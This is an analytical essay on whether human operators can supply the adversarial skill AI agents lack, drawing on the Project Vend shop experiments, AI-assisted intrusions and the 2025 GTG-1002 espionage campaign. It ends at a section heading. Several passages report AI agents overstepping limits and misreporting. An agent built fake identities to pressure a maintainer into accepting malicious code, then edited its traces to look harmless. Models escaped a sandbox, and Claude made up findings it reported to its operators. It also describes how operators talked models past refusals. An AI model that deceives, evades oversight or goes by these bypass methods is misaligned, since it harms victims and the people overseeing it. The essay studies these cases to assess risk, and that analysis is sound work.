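# Human operators as suppliers of the adversarial skill that AI agents lack

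## The claim that people can supply what AI agents lack

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much harm agents could do. Part of the disagreement concerns contested settings, where other people or systems notice what an actor does and try to stop it. Some think agents are weak in these settings and are therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Others reply that criminals, states or terrorists could handle the opposition themselves and use AI for the knowledge and labour they lack.

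Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a Claude agent run small shops in its offices. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent became reliable at finding stock and setting profitable prices, but staff kept fooling it. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the agent's AI boss. The agent believed this, confused naming the boss with choosing one, and announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the new chief executive.

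Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Claude models were used by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, which reached the data of roughly 200 organisations, AI agents did nearly all the work. The comparison with the shopkeeper is loose, because the models and the software around them were different. But the criminals needed Claude to write code and search through stolen systems quickly, which did not require it to be hard to fool, and they brought their own experience of extortion.

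### The argument and the reply

Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs:

1. Causing a catastrophe requires beating human opponents who adapt.
2. AI agents are weak at beating opponents who adapt.
3. So AI agents are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Published writing supports parts of this claim more often than the whole. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a sceptical essay in The New Atlantis, comes close to the claim about human opposition, arguing that plans that look clever on paper fail once other people respond to them. Its example is Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and sidelined his policy and military advisers, when he needed to know how Ukrainians would respond.

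The closest source for the claim that AI agents lack adversarial skill is *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk by Helen Toner on why AI may stay very good at some tasks and poor at others. Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts the "adversarialness" of a setting among the reasons. A military user of AI faces an enemy with every incentive to make it fail, while a scientist who uses it for research does not. Toner says that uneven progress is consistent with AI being very disruptive in the short run, and she does not conclude that catastrophe is unlikely. How weak agents are against opponents who respond is an empirical question, and the experimental results are changing quickly.

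The reply is compatible with both premises. It challenges the inference from them to the conclusion, which depends on the unstated assumption that the AI itself must have the skill to beat the opposition. A burglary crew needs someone who can talk to a suspicious neighbour, but that person doesn't have to be the one who opens the safe. Here, adversarial skill means the ability to prevail in a contested setting, and an operator is a person who directs an AI system in a harmful operation. The operators and the AI must have adversarial skill between them. If the operators have enough of it, the weakness of the agents shows only that agents are unlikely to cause a catastrophe without such operators.

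The general idea is familiar. Toner expects "centaurs", combinations of people and AI, to matter for quite a long time because people can do what AI does badly. She is talking about ordinary work, and the reply applies the same idea to crime and war.

Much of the everyday evidence that agents are weak in contested settings also counts against the sceptic, because it shows people fooling agents, and an operator benefits from a model that people can fool. An agent that believes a customer's claim about a vote may also believe a burglar's claim to have the owner's consent. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected records that criminals had left behind of their own sessions with AI models. Most of the time, the criminals got past a model's safeguards just by claiming to have permission.

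### The parts of adversarial skill

Adversarial skill, as used here, has three parts. Handling opposition means getting something from people who are trying to prevent it, such as a fair price from an experienced car dealer. Operational security means keeping plans, identities and traces hidden from those who would intervene. Friends planning a surprise party do this when they pay in cash and keep the date off a shared calendar. Improvisation means changing the plan during an operation when resistance or surprise defeats it. For example, if the guest comes home an hour early, a friend might meet her at the gate and take her for a walk.

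Real operators are better at some parts of this skill than others. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a breach of Mexican government agencies uncovered by the Israeli firm Gambit Security. The hacker said the work was part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. When Claude balked at instructions that included hiding the traces, the hacker dropped the conversation, tried a different approach and got through. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the time from refusal to live attack at 40 minutes. The hacker improvised competently, although against the AI's own safeguards. The same hacker's operational security was poor, and Gambit found extensive records of the Claude conversations in a publicly accessible place. Anthropic likewise calls the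 operational security of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates "mixed", and one of them exposed the address of a server used in the thefts.

The parts can also conflict with each other. According to the New Atlantis account, Putin's secrecy kept him from getting the information he needed to handle the opposition. A terrorist cell that trusts nobody has the same difficulty finding out whether its plan will work.

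An operator can exercise some adversarial skill in advance, as a burglar does by obtaining a convincing uniform, but must exercise some of it live, as when a guard stops the burglar and asks a question. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did both to the shop agent when Anthropic lent it to their newsroom. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the reporter Katherine Long spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, until it announced a giveaway. After Anthropic installed a better model and an AI supervisor, Long returned with a forged company document and false minutes of a board meeting. The shop agent and its supervisor both gave in and made everything free again.

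Stern writes that the forged papers were obviously AI-generated. This matters for the reply because nobody resists a forger while the forgery is being made. The operator and the model cooperate to prepare a disguise, even though it will later be used against an opponent. An AI that would lose an argument with a guard can still help with the uniform. The weakness of agents therefore matters most in live confrontations, and skill in those is what an operation most needs from its people.

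### Misuse, and AI that pursues harm by itself

The reply applies to misuse, in which a person wants the harm and uses AI to bring it about. It does not apply to an AI that pursues harm by itself, because such an AI has no experienced criminal working with it. The AI could try to recruit people or trick them into helping, but doing so without anyone raising the alarm already takes adversarial skill.

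Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, argues that AIs could be dangerous even if they lack some advanced capabilities, and that the odds in a confrontation between AI and humanity are not fixed. Both points may be right, but they are separate from the claim that people can supply what AI agents lack, and they need separate evidence.

A recent incident shows why the two kinds of danger need separate treatment. According to Cisco Talos, AI models in a sanctioned test, with their safeguards deliberately relaxed, escaped their isolated environment and broke into real systems. The AI companies Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the episode. Talos concludes that the capability now exists, that only malicious intent is missing, and that attackers will supply it in time. The break-in is evidence against the premise that agents are weak against opposition. But because no criminal directed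 the models, it provides little evidence about how well a criminal and an agent would work together.

### What the reply needs to be true

The reply holds only if four conditions are met. Willing people with adversarial skill must exist. They must be able to split the operation's tasks with the AI. The tasks the AI takes on must be the ones that had held them back. And the team must then be able to cause a catastrophe. If any condition isn't met for a given group, the reply fails for that group, so a later attempt to quantify it multiplies the four probabilities together.

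Some skilled people are clearly willing to carry out attacks for money. CSIS cites Akira, a cybercrime group that has hit more than 250 organisations. But people willing to cause the worst outcomes are harder to find. A gang that depends on ransoms wants victims who can pay, and has good reason to avoid the attention that mass death would bring.

The sessions that Cisco Talos examined suggest that AI can't easily make up for an operator's lack of skill either. One operator, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic but understood little of the code. When the model began to object, the operator had to argue with it at length over each repair. Skilled users got far more out of similar AI tools.

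Dividing labour between operator and AI works best when each can do its share without knowing what the other knows. Talos describes a bulk-mail operator who knew how email providers throttle senders and what a believable delivery report looks like, but was a weak programmer, so the model did nearly all the programming. The operator caught reports that made no sense and told the model to find out why. Even so, the system failed to sign its messages properly throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. The operator could see that something was wrong but could not fix it, and the model was often troubleshooting faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

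In the Mexican breach, the operator's role was less clearly separate from the AI's. CSIS writes that a single operator directed every stage. Gambit's chief strategy officer told Claims Journal that the AI produced thousands of reports on which internal targets the operator should attack next, and Gambit says the hacker also asked ChatGPT how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI says its tools refused. If Gambit is right, the AI was advising on the adversarial part of the work as well as doing the labour. These accounts warrant some caution because Live Science attributes the breach to a small group, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and Gambit published on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

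The condition that people most often overlook is that AI's share of the work must have been the bottleneck. The relevant quantity is uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, says that sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. AI therefore removes a real limit for a group that has the skill but not the hours. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made that claim about a 2025 extortion case. He said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one sophisticated person could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated people.

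CSIS finds that AI has helped moderately resourced groups most. Russia and China already had the people they needed, so AI has only refined what they do. Novices often cannot tell when the model's code is wrong. Moderately resourced groups can check the output, but before AI they lacked the resources to work at such speed and scale. The claim that people can supply what AI agents lack therefore fits these groups best.

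Anthropic takes a stronger view under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Most of its support is about labour and tools, which the AI already provides under the reply. In most of the operations it describes, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. If the heading were also true of adversarial skill, the sceptic's premise that agents are weak would be false and the reply would be unnecessary.

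### What counts as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, supplies a usable threshold. It defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The number of people is a legislative choice, and an earlier analysis by a California Assembly committee put it at more than 100.

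The law also specifies what the AI must have done. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so a hack that an operator directs from start to finish falls outside that clause, however much damage it does. Because such hacks are central to the reply, catastrophe here means harm above the law's thresholds, whoever gave the orders. The law also excludes information from a model if people could get substantially the same information from public sources, and that exclusion is worth keeping because it matches the bottleneck condition. The thresholds would miss a group that seized control of a country while killing fewer than 50 people, which most of us would still call a catastrophe.

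By this measure the criminal cases so far are small. The extortion case that Klein described hit at least 17 organisations. Anthropic (2025) attributes it to a "sophisticated cybercriminal operation", and The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. If 17 victims had each paid the top figure, the total would have been $8.5 million. The Mexican breach took documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records, but Gambit could not say what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

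State hacking has also done less than many experts predicted. CNAS notes that cyberattacks played a relatively modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, despite forecasts of a sweeping digital offensive. It attributes this to the labour and planning that such attacks require, which AI is supposed to provide. The record from 2022 is therefore better evidence of what skilled attackers could do without AI than of what they could do with it.

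## How AI systems perform against opponents who respond

The clearest support for the sceptic's second premise, that AI agents are weak at beating opponents who adapt, comes from the board game Go. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It did so even though it loses to human amateurs and KataGo was searching far enough ahead in those games to be superhuman.

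### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues had their program play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead, and let it learn only from its own side of each game. It therefore learned where KataGo goes wrong, but very little about how to play Go well. It could check how KataGo would respond to any position but had no access to the network's internal workings.

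The adversarial program first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that blocked this, they trained the program again, and it learned to lure KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture. Searching further ahead helped KataGo only partly, and it still lost 72% of games with ten million search steps per move. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat KataGo unaided.

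Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, which was to train the program on positions that contained the ring trick. The new networks defended well against the original attacker, but when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when that version searched heavily. For the second repair, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, then won 81% of games at a moderate level of search. The third repair was to rebuild the program around a different kind of neural network, but that program was also vulnerable to the ring trick. The repairs made some attacks less reliable when the defender searched deeply, but they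 mostly protected the program against attacks it had already faced.

This supports the premise less than it first seems to. The attacker could practise without limit against an exact copy of its opponent. A bank's security team can rarely do that with an intruder's AI agent, although it could if it knew which model the intruder was using and had access to it. People also easily learn to see the mistake, and Tseng and colleagues note that anyone can explain the defence to a novice. A decent amateur with permission to overrule KataGo would probably have stopped the ring trick. In the reply to the sceptic, criminals work with their agents in much the same way.

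### A shop that customers could talk round

Unlike Go programs, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop had to deal with liars. Anthropic ran the first phase in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, using Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and other customers then talked it into lowering their prices to match. It also gave away a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, the agent agreed that this was an excellent point and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. However, Anthropic reports that it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

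In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent had better tools and an AI manager meant to stop it giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the manager had the same blind spots as the agent because both were the same underlying model. A rule requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the manager did.

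The shop kept making errors that an experienced trader would have caught. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

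Anthropic suspects that much of this came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. It had not trained a model specifically for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation. The experiment therefore measured how a general-purpose assistant copes with hostile customers, and a developer who set out to build a suspicious shopkeeper might do much better. Sonnet 4.5 is also older than the models that have done best in recent hacking tests. The shop is good evidence that agents were easy to fool in 2025, but it tells us less about the agents of late 2026.

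### Attacks on networks that nobody defends

The most impressive contrary results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that the corporate attack would take a human about 20 hours.

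In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that people who disagreed about the model's abilities were sometimes talking about different versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April.

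AI systems are improving so fast that any claim of weakness soon goes out of date. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

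But none of these attacks faced an opponent, because AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools. Models aren't penalized for setting off alerts, and they start with network access, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In April, AISI promised to build ranges with monitoring and live incident response, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the work was under way. As of 26 October 2026, no title on AISI's blog announced a result from a defended range.

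The lack of defenders changes which behaviour succeeds. A model that practises on an undefended range can learn how to break in, but not how long it has before someone responds. A failed attempt there uses only computing time and the model can start afresh, so it can do well by trying everything. On a real company's defended network, a failed attempt may raise the alarm. The defenders may then look for the intruder, change the passwords or disconnect the machine that the attacker was relying on.

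RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. RAND had earlier found that hard hacking puzzles were very difficult for novices who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. With AI agents, people with no expertise can now solve all of those puzzles. That is a large change in who can do the technical work, but the puzzles don't include a security team that might notice the attacker.

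Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to opposition. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had agents try to spread through a simulated company network under three conditions: working alone, writing their own plan first, or following a human expert's plan. Agents completed the most tasks with the expert's plan, as expected if human operators supply skill that agents lack. They failed often in all three conditions, mostly for mundane reasons such as badly formed commands and mishandled login details. Mamun and colleagues call performance against defences that respond a critical gap in existing research.

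### Tests with somebody on the other side

A few tests include a live opponent. Anthropic describes one type of student contest in which teams defend vulnerable networks while attackers try to break in. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports on a competition in which Anthropic's AI competed against ten teams of eight college students. Anthropic's team of up to 32 AI agents worked with little help from the company's employees and came seventh of 11.

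Two people, Cowen and Anderson, were assigned to attack the AI team, and they used AI agents of their own. They supervised these agents closely, gave them particular tasks and tried to catch any serious missteps. The ranking isn't a fair comparison between students and AI, because the student teams faced different attackers. Still, the AI team finished ahead of four human teams while skilled people were attacking it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail whenever an opponent responds. However, this result concerns defence, and the sceptical argument is mainly about attack.

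Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, agree with the sceptic that AI lacks the strategic intuition people bring to competitive security, but they think software can supply some of it. Their program turns an agent's records into a map of possible routes through a network, works out the best strategy for attacker and defender when each responds to the other, and gives the agent a short summary. In a test of 44 runs, this raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%. When AI teams attacked and defended at the same time, a team whose agents shared one map won 52.4% of matches against unassisted agents, which won 28.6%.

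These numbers need some caution because several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested, and all 44 runs concerned a single known flaw. If the result held up more widely, it would weaken the sceptic's premise. It would also make the reply less necessary, because scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of tasks, would supply part of the skill that, on the reply's account, comes from people.

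Even a test with a live opponent can mislead if it reports only an average, because the ranking of defenders can change during the test. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 people play 40 rounds of a simple game, choosing which of six points in a network to protect from a program that was learning to attack it. Automated defenders did better than the people in the second ten rounds, but the people did slightly better in the last ten, when the attacker was mostly using what it had learned. The differences were small, and the attacker was much simpler than a modern AI agent.

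### Agents that argue with people

Of the skills involved in handling opposition, AI now looks strongest at persuasion. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Someone who listens to a canvasser may be reluctant to donate, but usually isn't trying to find out whether the canvasser is an impostor. An attacker has to deceive people who are looking for impostors and who can end the conversation or check the story with a colleague. Persuading people is also a different skill from resisting persuasion, so someone who is good at persuading might still be easy to deceive.

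In July 2026, an AI agent encountered a person who was suspicious. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the institute ran several models on a hacking challenge 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

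In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When challenged publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

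AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that the agent came close to succeeding in several cases and that its failure depended on human vigilance. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. It can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, and a mistake in some runs made the challenge appear impossible by legitimate means. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents behave this way, but better evidence of what an agent can do when it meets resistance. This agent improvised readily but still failed to win over a person who was paying attention.

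The agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month did so in a way few human intruders would choose. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*, an opinion column, says that most of their roughly 17,000 actions went nowhere and that the path that worked was hidden among the failures. A human attacker could not keep that up for days. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted detection picked up the first signals. The agents compensated for poor judgement with persistence, which made their attack noisy.

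### Staying hidden

Operational security still looks like the weakest part of AI agents' adversarial skill. In AISI's incident, the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on the site that hosted the project. The unusual traffic alerted AISI's security team. In *When the attacker is an AI agent*, the security company Sophos describes another agent's attack as "loud" and says that existing detection tools caught it. Sophos considers stealth difficult for AI to achieve.

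The evidence that AI agents lack the other two parts of adversarial skill, improvisation and handling opposition, is weaker. Agents no longer seem generally bad at improvising, although AI has falsely claimed success during a real intrusion and has failed against hardened networks when a low-skilled criminal used it. In handling opposition, agents are now good at persuading people, and most of the evidence that they are easily fooled comes from 2025 models.

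Even the judgement about operational security deserves only moderate confidence. Sophos sells detection tools and has a commercial interest in reporting that they work. More importantly, incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, so if some agents are already good at hiding, their attacks are the least likely to be included. AISI's agent was active from 25 July and the alarm came on 28 July, so even a clumsy agent can go unnoticed for a while when nobody is watching it closely.

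The agents in these tests and incidents also had little reason to avoid detection. AISI's ranges carry no penalty for setting off alerts, and nobody had told the agents in the July incidents to avoid attention. An operator could give that instruction and could stop an agent that kept trying noisy approaches. Researchers could use a range with active defenders to measure how much quieter this would make an agent.

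## An espionage campaign with a few human decisions, 2025

In September 2025, a group of hackers supervised Claude agents more closely than anyone supervised the agents in the July 2026 incidents. The hackers picked the victims, and the agents stopped for approval at set points. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the hackers GTG-1002 and identifies them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run software for its user.

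The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports as many as four. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. In Anthropic's shorter summary, people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

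A state-backed espionage group should have plenty of adversarial skill, so the case shows where such a group chose to use it.

### The work people did first

Before Claude could attack anyone, people had to build scaffolding that divided an attack into small technical tasks, gave the tasks to separate copies of Claude, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Jacob Klein of Anthropic says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this scaffolding was the hardest part of the system and took the most human effort. The hacking tools were mostly free programs that legitimate security testers also use.

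Anthropic later compared GTG-1002 with other users it had banned, giving each of 832 accounts a risk score (Guru, Moix and Klein 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). GTG-1002 got the maximum of 100, yet it used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out for the way its software chained the techniques together. The scoring method favours that result to some extent, because it gives extra points for tools that can automate actions, but the result still fits Klein's account. The most demanding human contribution was software engineering, a kind of labour that, according to the reply to the sceptic, AI can be expected to supply.

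The operators also had to deceive Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse this kind of work. They posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the attacks as defensive testing. The scaffolding helped by giving each copy of Claude a task that looked routine, without showing it the whole plan.

The operators used adversarial skill against Claude and its provider before any victim had a chance to respond. They handled opposition by talking Claude past its refusals, and they practised operational security by hiding the purpose of each task.

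### Six phases

People did almost all of the work in the first phase, which was choosing targets. An operator entered the name of an organisation and started the software, which then assigned Claude its first tasks.

In the second phase, Claude scouted several targets at once with almost no guidance. It listed their systems, examined how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses. In one successful break-in, it also mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable databases. The operators read the results and decided whether to go on.

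The third phase was the search for a way in. In one example from Anthropic, Claude found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the code would work and drafted a report. An operator read the report and approved the intrusion, which Claude then carried out. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Once inside, Claude began the fourth phase by collecting usernames, passwords and other credentials. It tested which systems each one opened and worked out how much access each gave. The operators reviewed what Claude had collected and decided whether it could enter the most sensitive systems.

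Anthropic considers the fifth phase, the theft of data, the most autonomous. Claude searched databases, sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service and created a hidden account so the hackers could return. In Anthropic's example this took two to six hours, and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Guru and colleagues give people a slightly larger role, writing that Claude gathered and compressed the files but the operator directed the final download.

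The sixth phase, record-keeping, ran alongside the others. Claude kept organised notes on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack, so one operator could take over from another without starting again. Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

### Which decisions took adversarial skill

Klein described the human role to The Wall Street Journal as a series of short replies, such as "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue". Some of these replies may have drawn on years of experience, and others may have been formalities. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attack would have gone just as well if a clerk who knew nothing about hacking had replaced the operator and approved everything. If so, the reply was only authorisation.

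The clerk would have been bad at choosing targets. Klein told CyberScoop that the list closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted, which a clerk wouldn't know. But knowing what an employer wants isn't adversarial skill. Anthropic doesn't report that the operators chose organisations because their defences looked weak, which would have taken adversarial skill.

The decision to move from scouting to intrusion is harder to classify. Organisations expect strangers to probe their public systems, but a break-in is more likely to set off an alarm. An experienced operator could have weighed that risk before approving, though two to ten minutes left little time to do so. The operators sometimes refused or questioned a step, but we don't know whether they did so because the step was risky or because Claude's report looked wrong.

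The rule about stolen credentials looks more like operational security. Claude could try most of them by itself, but it needed permission to enter particularly sensitive systems, where discovery would presumably have harmed the group most. Deciding what to take requires knowing which documents matter and considering whether a large download will attract attention. Guru and colleagues infer that the operator kept control of the most consequential decisions, which would explain why a person directed the download after Claude had done nearly everything else.

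In Anthropic's account, Claude did most of the improvising. According to Guru and colleagues, it adapted to unexpected systems and chose what to examine next without waiting for an operator. Anthropic doesn't describe a case where a victim's security team fought back and a person rescued the attack with a new plan.

Claude dealt with the victims' defences, and people dealt with Claude's safeguards and Anthropic's monitoring, which is nearly the reverse of the division of labour predicted in the reply.

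This would be a serious problem for the sceptic if the victims had resisted strongly, but there is little evidence that they did. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from an AI policy think tank, calls the targets well defended but also says that AI was scaling up attacks on existing gaps, such as outdated software and default passwords. Both can be true, since a company with a good security team may still have one forgotten server. But an agent that finds that server hasn't had to outwit the team. The attack also failed against most of the organisations, even with a state-backed group in charge.

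### Findings that weren't true

Claude often exaggerated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up. Anthropic reports that Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that, in one example, Claude claimed access to an internal system it had not entered.

The operators therefore had to check every result, which limited how much time they saved. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing, Anthropic's Logan Graham says this checking made the operation less effective overall. Graham leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. He also gives the most concrete estimate of what the hackers gained, though he calls it preliminary. He estimates that Claude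 did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

This checking required someone who knew what a real break-in looks like and could notice when Claude's account of one didn't make sense. That is technical expertise rather than adversarial skill, but the two overlap in practice because an attacker who acts on a false report makes failed attempts that may alert the defenders.

The errors also help explain why the operators built approval steps into their software. Graham told Congress that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. Klein said that Claude didn't move from listing a target's systems to testing them until a person had reviewed the list. Neither statement shows that Claude would have failed without approval. The operators may have kept the steps because they didn't trust Claude's reports, because their superiors wanted control over attacks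 on foreign governments, or because nobody had tried working without them.

### How Anthropic noticed

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, prompting an immediate staff investigation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The company says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

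The group tried to hide its activity by using many accounts, splitting the work across separate copies of Claude and routing its traffic through a network that concealed its origin. Each copy of Claude saw only a harmless-looking fragment, but Anthropic could look across accounts and recognise the attack from the combined fragments.

The group seems to have been less careful about hiding its working hours. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to do nothing during a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. This is weak evidence of who they were, because another group could imitate a Chinese office timetable, but Klein said that Anthropic had further evidence that it couldn't disclose.

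Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, offered CyberScoop a different explanation. She argued that Chinese state hackers could use their own private models and that a big American provider was likely to catch them, so perhaps they wanted the US government to see what they could do. This is possible, but it's hard to reconcile with their efforts at concealment. Graham gave Congress a simpler explanation, that they used an American model because it was the best available. Just Security likewise describes them as going ahead despite the risk of exposure.

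If Graham is right, the group accepted worse secrecy in exchange for better labour. The trade may have been worth it, because the operators had up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed them, and they stole sensitive information from some of the victims. Poor operational security ended this use of Claude, but the espionage may have continued. If the operators had already handed their access to other teams, banning the accounts would not by itself have removed the intruders.

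### Doubts about the evidence

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and security researchers objected to this as soon as the company published its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools already detect them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

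Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for more detail on which tasks AI had sped up, which the hackers could have done with standard tools, how often people had intervened, and how reliable Claude's work had been.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Graham repeated this under oath. This largely answers Beaumont's practical complaint, at least for organisations with such an agreement. It doesn't answer Easterly, because indicators can show that an attack happened but not how much of it a model carried out. To check the 80 to 90% figure, an outsider would need records of what the operators asked and what Claude did.

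Later publications add less support than their number suggests. Guru and colleagues give more detail about the intrusions, but they also work for Anthropic. MITRE, which maintains a widely used database of hacking techniques, cites the same source for every technique in its entry on the campaign. It is also more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, describing the group as a "likely China nexus" actor. China rejects the attribution. Its embassy in Washington accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China, and the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that the foreign ministry accused Anthropic of having no evidence.

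The campaign was probably real. Anthropic named a foreign government, briefed the authorities, notified victims who could have contradicted it, and admitted that hackers had misused its product for up to two weeks. How much Claude contributed is much less certain.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

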